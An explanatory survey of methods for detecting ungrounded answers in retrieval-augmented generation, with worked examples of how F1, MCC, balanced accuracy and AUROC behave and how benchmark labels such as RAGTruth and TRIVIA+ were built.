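# Detecting ungrounded answers: LLM judges, NLI models, fine-tuned classifiers, span detectors and embedding similarity compared

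## What makes an answer ungrounded, and what kinds of detector look for it?

Language models often answer questions from documents supplied with the question, such as a product manual, a set of court judgments or a meeting transcript. These documents are the answer's context. An answer is grounded if the context supports everything the answer states, and ungrounded otherwise. A detector is any method that takes a context and an answer and returns a score or verdict on whether the answer is grounded.

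Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes RAG as two steps. A search system picks out passages that look relevant to the question, and the language model then writes its answer from a prompt containing both the question and the passages. To give the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval has to rely on what it learned in training, while a RAG system can look the case up. The search may fetch the wrong passages, or the model may write something that the passages do not contain. Groundedness concerns only the second failure.

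### Support and truth

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, gives a practical reason to check whether an answer is supported rather than whether it is true, namely that a RAG system is meant to answer from its passages. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, gives a theoretical reason, arguing that in the worst case no signal inside a model can certify that a statement is true, whereas checking that an answer stays within its evidence requires only the answer and the evidence.

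An answer can be true but ungrounded, or grounded but false. The annotation guidelines in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) include an article that quotes a man named Docter on a possible fifth *Toy Story* film. The answer under review calls him Pete Docter, Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. That is true, but the article doesn't give his job title, so the correct label is "Not Mentioned". Under the same guidelines, annotators must accept an answer that is plainly wrong by common knowledge if the article supports it.

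That second situation also occurs outside annotation manuals. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website about tech journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, a stunt he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, then ranked him first and cited his win at a championship he had invented, so the summary was false even though it was grounded in his page.

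Correct answers that their sources don't fully support seem to be common, at least in Google's AI Overviews. The AI company Oumi ran the questions from a public factual benchmark through Google Search and checked the resulting overviews against the pages they cited. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February, after Google changed the underlying model. Over the same months, the share of those correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56%.

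These figures need some care because Oumi judged correctness only on the fact the question asked for, but judged support on every claim in the overview. An overview may therefore be labelled "correct but ungrounded" because of an unsupported side remark, whether or not that remark is true. Oumi also could not see what Google's model had read, so it used the cited text fragments instead. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble real searches.

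Terminology also varies. Magesh and colleagues call an answer grounded only if it cites legal authority that applies to the question, so an answer faithful to a case from the wrong jurisdiction would pass an ordinary groundedness check but fail theirs. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word widened from text ungrounded in a source to text that is false about the world, so a published "hallucination detector" may test for either.

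### Contradictions and additions

Suppose a model is given this context: "The warranty covers parts for two years. Labour is covered for one year." A customer asks about the warranty, and the model answers: "The warranty covers parts and labour for two years. Claims must be filed online." The first sentence of the answer contradicts the context, which gives labour one year. The second adds a requirement that may be real but that the context neither supports nor contradicts.

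An answer is ungrounded if it contradicts its source or adds information the source doesn't support. Researchers use different names for these two cases. Chen and colleagues call them intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, and Bouke calls them evident conflict and baseless information. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of legal claims, uses the labels Supported, Refuted and Not Found and maps them to entailment, contradiction and neutral, the three classes of natural language inference (NLI).

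It is harder to decide how much inference to allow, because readers disagree about whether a claim adds to the context or obviously follows from it. The guidelines from Chen and colleagues are unusually explicit about this. Paraphrase and arithmetic on numbers in the text both count as support. For example, a context in which a company will "pick, pack, ship" products supports the claim that it handles fulfilment logistics. Annotators may look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people, which is why Docter's job title counts as unsupported.

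Some definitions exclude additions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model not to flag content merely because it is absent from the reference. This rule is sensible for open-domain questions with a reference answer, since a short reference answer omits many true things. Applied to the warranty, though, the rule would allow the sentence about online filing unless someone could show it to be false.

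The definition of an ungrounded answer can greatly change the reported error rate. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, tested RAG systems on questions about European data protection law and the Luxembourg civil code. When GPT-4 answered the data protection questions from passages found by keyword search, the passages supported 92.4% of its claims. Another 4.7% lacked support but matched the reference answer, so the benchmark attributed them to the model's own knowledge and counted only the remaining 2.9% as hallucinations. The definition used above would count both groups as ungrounded, for a rate of 7.6%.

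### One answer, four levels of label

Annotators and detectors can work on the whole answer, on sentences, on single claims or on words, and the warranty answer looks different at each level.

| Level | Unit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Both sentences together | Ungrounded |
| Sentence | "The warranty covers parts and labour for two years." | Contradicted |
| Sentence | "Claims must be filed online." | Not mentioned |
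| Claim | The warranty covers parts for two years. | Supported |
| Claim | The warranty covers labour for two years. | Contradicted |
| Claim | Claims must be filed online. | Not mentioned |
| Word | "and labour"; "Claims must be filed online" | Ungrounded |
| Word | All other words | Grounded |

So the ungrounded share is one answer out of one, two sentences out of two, two claims out of three, or seven words out of fourteen. These counts also depend on choices that someone else might make differently. A coarser splitter would keep "parts and labour for two years" as a single claim, leaving no claim supported. At word level, one annotator might mark only "labour" and another "labour for two years". *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks in this field differ, points out that both are plausible ways to mark the same error.

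An answer usually counts as ungrounded if even one of its sentences is ungrounded. Bouke labels each sentence 1 if it contains ungrounded text and 0 otherwise, then gives the answer the highest of these labels. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The date and the description of the battle as a turning point are right, but the middle sentence puts casualties at over 50,000, a number that the context does not give, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful.

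Under this rule, long answers fail more often than short ones of the same quality. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports results for GPT-5 on data protection questions, again with keyword search. Only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims were bad, yet 20.1% of its answers contained at least one bad claim. The answers averaged 17.9 claims each, which roughly accounts for the gap. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of being bad, about 24% of answers would contain at least one bad claim (1 − 0.985^17.9). Half of the affected answers had exactly one. A reader who sees only the percentage of bad claims will think much better of the system than one who sees only the percentage of affected answers.

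Belikova and Rykov note that verdicts on words or sentences can usually be combined into a verdict on the whole answer, but if a detector gives only a verdict on the whole answer, locating the fault takes a further step.

### Five families of detector

Embedding similarity is the simplest approach. A model converts the context and the answer each into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that are close together. The detector measures how close the two vectors are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Low similarity is a sign that the answer may be ungrounded. Computing the similarity requires no labelled examples of ungrounded answers.

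An NLI model takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version in which a language model first splits the answer into claims, and the NLI model then compares each claim with the most relevant passage. NLI models are trained on general collections of labelled sentence pairs, so a user can apply one without collecting groundedness labels.

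A fine-tuned classifier also takes a context and a claim or answer, but it is trained on examples labeled as supported or not. It typically returns one probability. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model in Bouke's comparison, is one example.

Span detectors label each word, or fragment of a word, as grounded or ungrounded, so they show which parts of an answer are ungrounded. One example is LettuceDetect, which *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compares with its own toolkit of detectors. Training a span detector requires answers in which someone has marked the unsupported words, as human annotators did for the RAGTruth dataset.

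The last family is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to give a verdict. In their prompt, Chen and colleagues give the model the article, the question and the answer, define what counts as support, and ask it to reason step by step before picking one of two labels. A judge needs no training examples, though some users add a few to the prompt.

Other detectors probe a model's internal states or measure agreement among repeated samples instead of comparing the answer directly with its context.

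The boundaries between the families are partly conventional. Parchiev and colleagues use "judge" for NLI-style models, trained encoders and prompted language models alike, so the family name given to a method in a published result is weak evidence of what the method does. It is more useful to distinguish detectors by their need for labelled data. According to Belikova and Rykov, more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on material like its training data but less portable to other domains, models and label definitions.

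### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged. Suppose an NLI model gives the three warranty claims entailment probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.10. *HalluScan* defines an answer's suspicion score as one minus the average of these probabilities, so this answer scores 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags it.

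The same threshold can miss the same kind of error in a long answer. If seventeen of an answer's eighteen claims have an entailment probability of 0.95 and one has 0.05, the suspicion score is 0.10 and the answer passes, although one unsupported claim is enough to make it ungrounded. Scoring the answer by its worst claim would give 0.95 in both cases, but a single misjudged claim could then get a grounded answer flagged. Bouke compared averaging with worst-sentence scoring using a different score, based on how much less likely a sentence becomes when the context is removed. On RAGTruth, the chance that an ungrounded answer ranked as more suspicious than a grounded one rose from 0.736 with the average to 0.814 with the worst sentence. On a set of short-answer questions, the gain was small enough that it could be noise.

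Choosing the threshold usually takes labelled examples, even for detectors that need none for training. Parchiev and colleagues pick the value that gives the best F1, a common accuracy score, on their training data. Chen and colleagues pick it on the test data and acknowledge that this may inflate their results. A judge that returns only one of two labels has no numerical threshold to adjust, but the wording of its prompt also affects how much it flags. For example, a judge instructed to flag anything beyond "reasonable inference" will flag more or less depending on what the model treats as reasonable.

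A threshold that suits a benchmark may also be wrong for a working system, because test sets often contain far more ungrounded text than ordinary traffic. Bouke recommends basing the threshold on the cost of reviewing a flagged sentence and a realistic estimate of how many sentences are ungrounded.

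## What do F1, Matthews correlation and the other scores measure?

Once a detector has a threshold, each verdict is one of four types. "Positive" here means ungrounded, so a true positive (TP) is an ungrounded case that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is one it misses. A false positive (FP) is a grounded case that the detector flags by mistake, and a true negative (TN) is one it passes.

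*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the rates needed to fill in this table for one of the models its system combines, a commercial model it calls Reader A. Reader A is a decision model, which returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Hobbs and Hinson ran it on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of claims with source documents and human labels. In the part drawn from RAGTruth, Reader A kept 92.7% of the 15,102 supported claims and caught 78.9% of the 1,269 unsupported ones. Multiplying each rate by its number of claims gives the counts for the table.

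| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 1,001 (TP) | 268 (FN) | 1,269 |
| Grounded | 1,102 (FP) | 14,000 (TN) | 15,102 |

All the usual scores for a detector with a fixed threshold come from these four numbers.

| Score | Formula | Reader A | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.92 | Which kind of case the errors fall on |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.48 | Missed ungrounded cases |
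| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.79 | False alarms |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.59 | Grounded cases correctly passed |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.86 | How common ungrounded cases are |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.57 | No cell, but it shifts with the share of ungrounded cases |

Balanced accuracy is the average of 0.789 and 0.927, which is 0.858. Precision is 1,001 / 2,103, or 0.476, so more than half of Reader A's flags are false alarms. Precision is much lower because grounded claims outnumber ungrounded ones by about twelve to one, so the 7.3% of grounded claims that Reader A wrongly flags outnumber the 78.9% of ungrounded claims it correctly flags.

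F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 2 × 0.476 × 0.789 / (0.476 + 0.789) = 0.594. The numerator of MCC is 1,001 × 14,000 − 1,102 × 268 = 13,718,664, and the denominator is √(2,103 × 1,269 × 15,102 × 14,268), or about 23,980,000, so MCC is 0.572.

Plain accuracy is nearly useless here. Reader A gets 91.6% of the claims right, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 92.2%.

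F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. With supported claims as the positive class, Reader A's F1 is 2 × 14,000 / (2 × 14,000 + 268 + 1,102) = 0.953. The same verdicts gave 0.594 when unsupported claims were the positive class. Balanced accuracy and MCC don't change. Papers differ in which class they choose. *LRP4RAG* (2024) defines a true positive as a normal answer correctly recognised as normal, so its F1 can't be compared directly with an F1 for ungrounded answers. Macro F1 is the average of the two one-class scores. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.539 for the ungrounded class and a macro F1 of 0.752 for the same detector.

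### The detector that flags everything

An F1 score means little without a baseline to compare it with. One baseline is a detector that flags every case. If a share p of the cases is ungrounded, this detector catches all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is p. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p).

Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 at p = 50%. It gives 0.62 at 44.5%, the share in a small question-answering set called Dolly, and 0.52 at 35%, the share in the TRIVIA+ benchmark that Chen and colleagues built. Their best F1 scores on the two sets were similar, 0.667 on Dolly and 0.694 on TRIVIA+, but the first is only 5 points above flagging everything and the second is about 18 points above it.

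Flagging every claim can earn a very high F1 when most claims are unsupported. In REVEAL, another part of LLM-AggreFact, 1,310 of 1,710 claims are unsupported, so flagging everything earns an F1 of 0.87. Reader A catches 80.8% of the unsupported claims there and keeps 95.2% of the supported ones, but its F1 is only slightly higher, at 0.89. Its balanced accuracy of 0.88 and MCC of 0.67 show its advantage over flagging everything much more clearly.

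MCC gives the flag-everything detector no credit at any p. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) note in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* that MCC equals the Pearson correlation between verdicts and labels when both are coded as 0 or 1, and a verdict that never varies cannot vary with the label. Strictly, the formula gives 0/0 for such a detector, since TN and FN are both zero. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replace the empty cells with a tiny number ε. The numerator then shrinks in proportion to ε and the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio tends to 0. Balanced accuracy also gives no credit for flagging everything, since it is 0.5 for any detector that flags everything, flags nothing or tosses a coin.

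### F1 against MCC

Chicco and Jurman make the standard argument for preferring MCC in the same article. F1 changes when the positive and negative labels are swapped, and it does not use true negatives, so a classifier can get every case in one class wrong and still score well. In their clearest example, 91 patients are sick and 9 are healthy. A classifier that correctly identifies 90 of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95, but an MCC of −0.03. They recommend MCC for binary classification in every field.

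F1 is misleadingly high in this example because the positive class is the large one, so how far the same applies to groundedness depends on the dataset. Chicco and Jurman also give a case with 11 positives and 89 negatives, in which the classifier finds only 2 of the positives. F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31 in that case, so both are low enough to show that the classifier is poor. F1 does not overstate a detector's performance in this way when ungrounded cases are rare and count as positive, as in the RAGTruth claims. It does on sets like REVEAL, and to a lesser extent on the many test sets that are close to half ungrounded.

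Critics of MCC object to its dependence on class shares. *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) concludes from experiments that MCC deteriorates seriously on imbalanced data and is unsuitable for it, nearly the opposite of Chicco and Jurman's view. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, checks common scores against five properties, such as correcting for chance and staying the same when the class shares change. Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, has all five, while MCC corrects for chance but changes with the class shares. Opitz also finds that additional errors can raise MCC, but algebraically this can happen only with three or more classes, so it doesn't affect grounded/ungrounded verdicts.

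The objection about class shares is correct. If Reader A kept the same two rates, 78.9% and 92.7%, on a set where half the claims were ungrounded, its MCC would rise from 0.57 to 0.72 and its F1 from 0.59 to 0.85, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.86. MCC or F1 scores from different datasets are therefore comparable only if the datasets have similar shares of ungrounded claims.

Balanced accuracy doesn't measure how many flags are right. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) also prefer MCC to this score, in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. On the RAGTruth claims, Hobbs and Hinson's combined system catches 90.8% of the ungrounded claims, more than Reader A, but keeps 84.9% of the grounded ones, fewer than Reader A. It scores higher than Reader A on balanced accuracy (0.88 to 0.86) but lower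 on F1 (0.49 to 0.59) and MCC (0.50 to 0.57).

The combined system catches about 151 more ungrounded claims and raises about 1,178 more false alarms, or roughly eight for each extra catch. Under balanced accuracy, one catch offsets about twelve false alarms on this dataset, because grounded claims outnumber ungrounded ones by about twelve to one. Whether eight false alarms per extra catch is acceptable depends on how much a missed error harms the user, which none of these scores measures.

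Such disagreements mostly arise between classifiers with similar scores. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) compared pairs of classifiers that predict faulty software. The odds that F1 and MCC disagreed about which classifier was better were about 4.4 times as high among the pairs with the smallest F1 differences as among those with the largest. Groundedness detectors often have similar scores, so it seems wise to compare results across datasets with balanced accuracy and within one dataset with MCC or F1 (with its floor), and to publish the two underlying rates in either case. Opitz likewise recommends reporting recall for each class when there are few classes.

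### Getting MCC from published rates

Groundedness studies rarely report MCC. They could follow *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of invented content in computer code, which derives MCC for its judges from the share of correct completions they accept and the share of false ones they reject. *LRP4RAG* reports F1 and a Pearson correlation, which equals MCC if it is calculated from binary verdicts and labels.

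The missing figure is easy to recover. Let r be the share of ungrounded cases caught, s the share of grounded cases passed, and p the share of cases that are ungrounded. The detector then flags a share q = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s) of everything, and

MCC = (r + s − 1) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

For Reader A, p is 0.0775 and q is 0.1285, so MCC = 0.716 × √(0.0715 / 0.1120) = 0.57, as before.

A full table of counts is better still. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reports one for its fine-tuned classifier on the same RAGTruth claims. The classifier caught 984 ungrounded claims and missed 282, and it passed 13,649 grounded claims and wrongly flagged 1,396. The paper emphasises the balanced accuracy of 84.0%, but the counts also give an F1 of 0.54, an MCC of 0.52 and a precision of 0.41. The precision would matter to a company planning to show every flag to an employee,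 because more than half of the flags in this test were false alarms.

You can use the same two rates to predict precision on other traffic, as Opitz points out, provided the new material is no harder. Precision is p × r / q. If only 2% of a company's claims were ungrounded, Reader A's precision would fall to about 0.18, or more than four false alarms for every correct flag.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

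A detector that returns a number has a different F1 at each threshold, and each F1 depends partly on which answers happen to be in the test set. Researchers who try every threshold on the test set and report the highest F1 are choosing a threshold that partly fits those particular answers. The published F1 therefore tends to be higher than the detector would achieve on new answers.

Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 guarantees a score of at least 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of answers that are ungrounded, however bad the detector is, because one option is to flag every answer. Chen and colleagues tuned their thresholds this way, and one of their results seems close to this minimum. On RAGTruth questions, a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated samples from GPT-4-mini got an F1 of 0.342. The accuracy, precision and recall in their results imply that about 18% of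 the test answers were ungrounded, which makes the minimum 0.31. The detector flagged most answers, so it caught 93.8% of the ungrounded ones, but only 35.8% of its verdicts were right.

Chen and colleagues explain that the share of ungrounded answers differed between their validation and test data, and say they treated all methods alike. But their LLM judges had no threshold to tune, so tuning could only have inflated the other methods' scores. Their finding that a plain judge performs about as well as trained detectors therefore, if anything, understates the judge's relative performance.

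Tuning on the evaluation data may inflate scores only slightly when there is little to tune and plenty of data. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of detectors that read a language model's internal states, used its evaluation data to tune the weight for blending two detectors, which added 0.016 to F1 and 0.0004 to AUROC. Tuning on separate data is cleaner and takes no more work. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) set its threshold on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers and applied it unchanged to the 2,700 test answers.

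### What AUROC measures

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random ungrounded case gets a higher suspicion score than a random grounded one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(ungrounded score > grounded score) + ½ P(the scores are equal).

The name AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from an equivalent definition. The curve plots recall against the share of grounded cases flagged at each threshold, from high to low, and AUROC is the area under it.

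Suppose a detector gives two ungrounded answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three grounded ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The ungrounded answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an ungrounded and a grounded answer, so AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches one ungrounded answer, misses the other and raises one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.5. If every score is halved, the order is unchanged and AUROC is still 0.83, but the detector flags nothing at 0.5 and its F1 is 0. AUROC therefore indicates how well the detector might work at some threshold, but doesn't measure how well it works at the threshold in use.

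Published results also show high AUROC alongside much lower F1. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a decision model named Jev on a multi-turn version of RAGTruth and found an AUROC of 0.976 but an F1 of 0.522 at a threshold of 0.5. The set had only 12 positives. Catching all 12 along with 22 false alarms would produce that F1, and 22 false alarms barely lower AUROC if grounded answers are plentiful. In *Grounding Probes*, a detector with an AUROC of 0.894 had an overall F1 of 0.763 at a threshold of 0.5, but an F1 of about 0.40 on two models that gave ungrounded answers only about 10% of the time.

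Mixing answers from different models or tasks in one test set can also inflate AUROC. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the share of ungrounded answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. On an equal mix of answers from these two models, a detector that only recognised Llama's writing style and ignored the context would catch 92% of the ungrounded answers and pass 66% of the grounded ones, for an AUROC of 0.79. Real detectors also benefit from such differences. When *Grounding Probes* computed AUROC separately for each type of task and averaged the results, it fell from 0.894 to 0.859.

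AUROC can also mislead when a judge returns only a label. Ties count half, so the judge's AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.766 for their judge and 0.795 for a sampling detector built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sampling detector's AUROC reflects how well it ranks answers across all thresholds, while the judge's reflects a single operating point. At the threshold they chose for it, the sampling detector's balanced accuracy is about 0.75, slightly below the judge's 0.766.

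Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, would drop AUROC as the standard score. That goes too far when choosing a detector whose threshold will be set later on local data, because AUROC measures how well the detector ranks ungrounded answers above grounded ones, and no threshold can fix a poor ranking. A detector already in use should be judged by its counts of correct and incorrect classifications at its actual threshold.

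### Scoring marked words

Scoring a span detector also requires deciding how much credit to give a mark in roughly the right place. Character-level F1 treats each character as a separate case. Precision is the share of the characters the detector marked that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's characters that the detector found. Intersection over union, the usual overlap score, is the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that at least one marked.

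Suppose an annotator marks "labour" in the warranty answer and a detector marks "labour for two years". The annotator's span has 6 characters, all of which are in the detector's 20-character span. Precision is 6/20 = 0.30 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.46. The overlap score is 6/20 = 0.30. A middling span score can therefore result from different marking habits as much as from missed errors. For a single pair of markings, the two scores always rank detectors in the same order, because F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

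The score also depends on how researchers average it. If they pool the characters of all answers, one long invented paragraph can outweigh dozens of wrong dates. If they score each answer and then average, they need a rule for answers with no ungrounded text, where the formula gives 0/0. They commonly give such an answer a 1 if the detector also marks nothing. On a set where 80% of the answers are grounded, a detector that never marks a word would then average 0.80.

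Many studies, including *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, convert spans to verdicts on whole answers. A detector then gets full credit for an ungrounded answer even if it marks the wrong sentence.

### How much of a score is chance

A test set is a sample, and the number of ungrounded cases usually limits how precisely it can measure a detector. AggreFact-CNN, the news-summary part of LLM-AggreFact, has 558 claims, but only 57 are unsupported. Reader A caught 21 of those 57 (36.8%). The standard error of that proportion is √[0.368 × 0.632 / 57], or about 6.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 24% to 49%. On the 1,269 unsupported RAGTruth claims, the same calculation gives an interval of only about 2 points either side of the measured recall of 78.9%. The Jev test has only 12 ungrounded cases,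 so a detector that caught 9 of them could have a true recall between about 43% and 95%.

F1 and averages over several datasets have no such simple formula, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Hobbs and Hinson resampled 10,000 times. Their system's balanced accuracy on AggreFact-CNN is 76.45%, with an interval from 69.8% to 83.0%. Its average over all eleven datasets is uncertain by about a point either way, and the top five published systems on that leaderboard are within one point of each other. Resampling single claims may also understate the uncertainty, because claims about the same document tend to be similarly easy or hard.

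Itaya and colleagues derive confidence intervals for MCC directly. Because the sampling distribution of MCC is often skewed, they recommend calculating the interval after applying Fisher's z transformation, ½ log[(1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC)], then converting its ends back to the MCC scale. They use a separate method for the difference in MCC between two detectors tested on the same cases. The same cases tend to be hard for both detectors, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, and the difference can often be estimated more precisely than either score. Overlapping intervals for the two scores therefore don't establish that the detectors are equally good.

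None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter detector and a 13-billion-parameter one five times each, changing only the random seed. One run of each size failed. In the remaining runs, the larger model scored 3.93 F1 points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

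## How much do results depend on where the labels come from?

Every score in the previous section was calculated as if the labels were correct. But benchmarks differ in who decides which answers count as ungrounded and in where the errors come from. These differences are large enough that the same detector can look almost perfect on one benchmark and mediocre on another.

### How the main datasets were made

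*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains natural errors, which models made without being told to. The dataset has 2,965 inputs of three kinds: everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, records of restaurants and bars to turn into a short description, and news articles to summarise. Six models responded to every input, producing 17,790 answers. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields independently marked the ungrounded words in each answer, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers but only 78.8% on spans.

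Some of the labels follow conventions that a user may not share. If a business record has an empty Wi-Fi field and the model writes that there is no Wi-Fi, the statement is labeled ungrounded, because other records give an explicit "no". Niu and colleagues tag these cases, as well as additions that may well be true, so that users can exclude them. The errors also come mostly from weak models, with Llama 2 and Mistral-7B producing 89% of the ungrounded answers and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the rest.

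The HaluEval dataset contains prompted errors, which are wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote on instruction and a filtering step selected (*HaluEval*, 2023). According to *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), the dataset has 30,000 generated examples and 5,000 human-labelled ChatGPT answers to general queries. Prompted errors need no separate labelling because the instruction serves as the label. But a model told to write a wrong answer may write one that the context supports, and *HaluEval* acknowledges that quality depends on how well ChatGPT follows complicated instructions.

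Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, looked for hard cases. They ran five detectors over ten models' existing summaries of short passages, and picked passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Two or three annotators labelled each summary independently, then discussed their differences. In the first round, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. The first version has 660 summaries, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a version with 750.

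Choosing summaries on which two detectors disagree lowers those detectors' scores, because one of them must be wrong each time. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, about chance level, and warned that the rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in their test with a plain prompt, but 79.5% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* with a prompting method called FaithJudge.

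FaithBench also labels an addition "benign" if the passage doesn't support it but common knowledge or logic does. Pete Docter's job title would probably qualify. Bao and colleagues count benign additions as grounded when they score detectors. Counting them as ungrounded would raise the share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries with a fault from 62% to 84%.

LLM-AggreFact pools human-labeled claims from existing datasets. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced both this benchmark and the MiniCheck classifier, used 12,949 test claims from ten datasets. Adding 16,371 claims from RAGTruth later brought the total to 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. The source datasets used different labels, so *MiniCheck* converts them all to supported or unsupported, counting partly supported claims as unsupported. It leaves out HaluEval because errors written on request are unnatural. It also leaves out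 a set of biographies because the annotators may have checked claims against articles other than the ones supplied.

| Dataset | Who wrote the text being checked | Who supplied the labels | Ungrounded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (June 2023 versions), three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B | Two annotators per answer | 43% of answers |
| HaluEval (questions) | GPT-3.5 for the wrong answers | The instruction to write a wrong answer | 50% of answers |
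| FaithBench | Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | Two or three annotators per summary, then discussion | 67% of summaries |
| LLM-AggreFact | Older summarisation models, language models and AI search engines up to early 2024, Wikipedia editors | Annotators of the eleven source datasets | 8% to 77% of claims, depending on the set |
| TRIVIA+ | An unnamed commercial model from 2024, Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Two to six annotators per sentence | 35% of answers |

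None of these datasets contains answers from a model released in the past two years. That probably matters, since better models make fewer errors. In TRIVIA+, 18% of the commercial model's answers are ungrounded, compared with 43% of Mixtral's. We can't tell from these datasets whether the errors that current models still make are also harder to detect.

### TRIVIA+ and its annotators

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ because existing benchmarks had short contexts. They took questions and reference texts from five public question-answering datasets. To avoid paying people to label thousands of good answers, they first asked the commercial model the questions and kept only those where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. They then asked the other two models the same questions. The resulting 3,224 answers have contexts that average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000,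 while the contexts for RAGTruth's questions reach only about 2,800.

The labelling was unusually careful, with eighteen annotators trained over two rounds. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two agreeing annotators would be right at least 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). The shortfall suggests that some sentences mislead several people in the same way.

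Two annotators labelled each sentence in the first third of the data. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if the four still had no clear majority, another two did, for a maximum of six labels. For the rest of the data, Chen and colleagues dropped the weakest annotators and collected three labels per sentence. They identified the weakest annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of disagreements.

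Even so, the final labels can't be perfect. If three annotators were each right 77% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 87% of the time. Dropping weak annotators should raise that figure, and shared mistakes should lower it. Agreement among three annotators was 0.46 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

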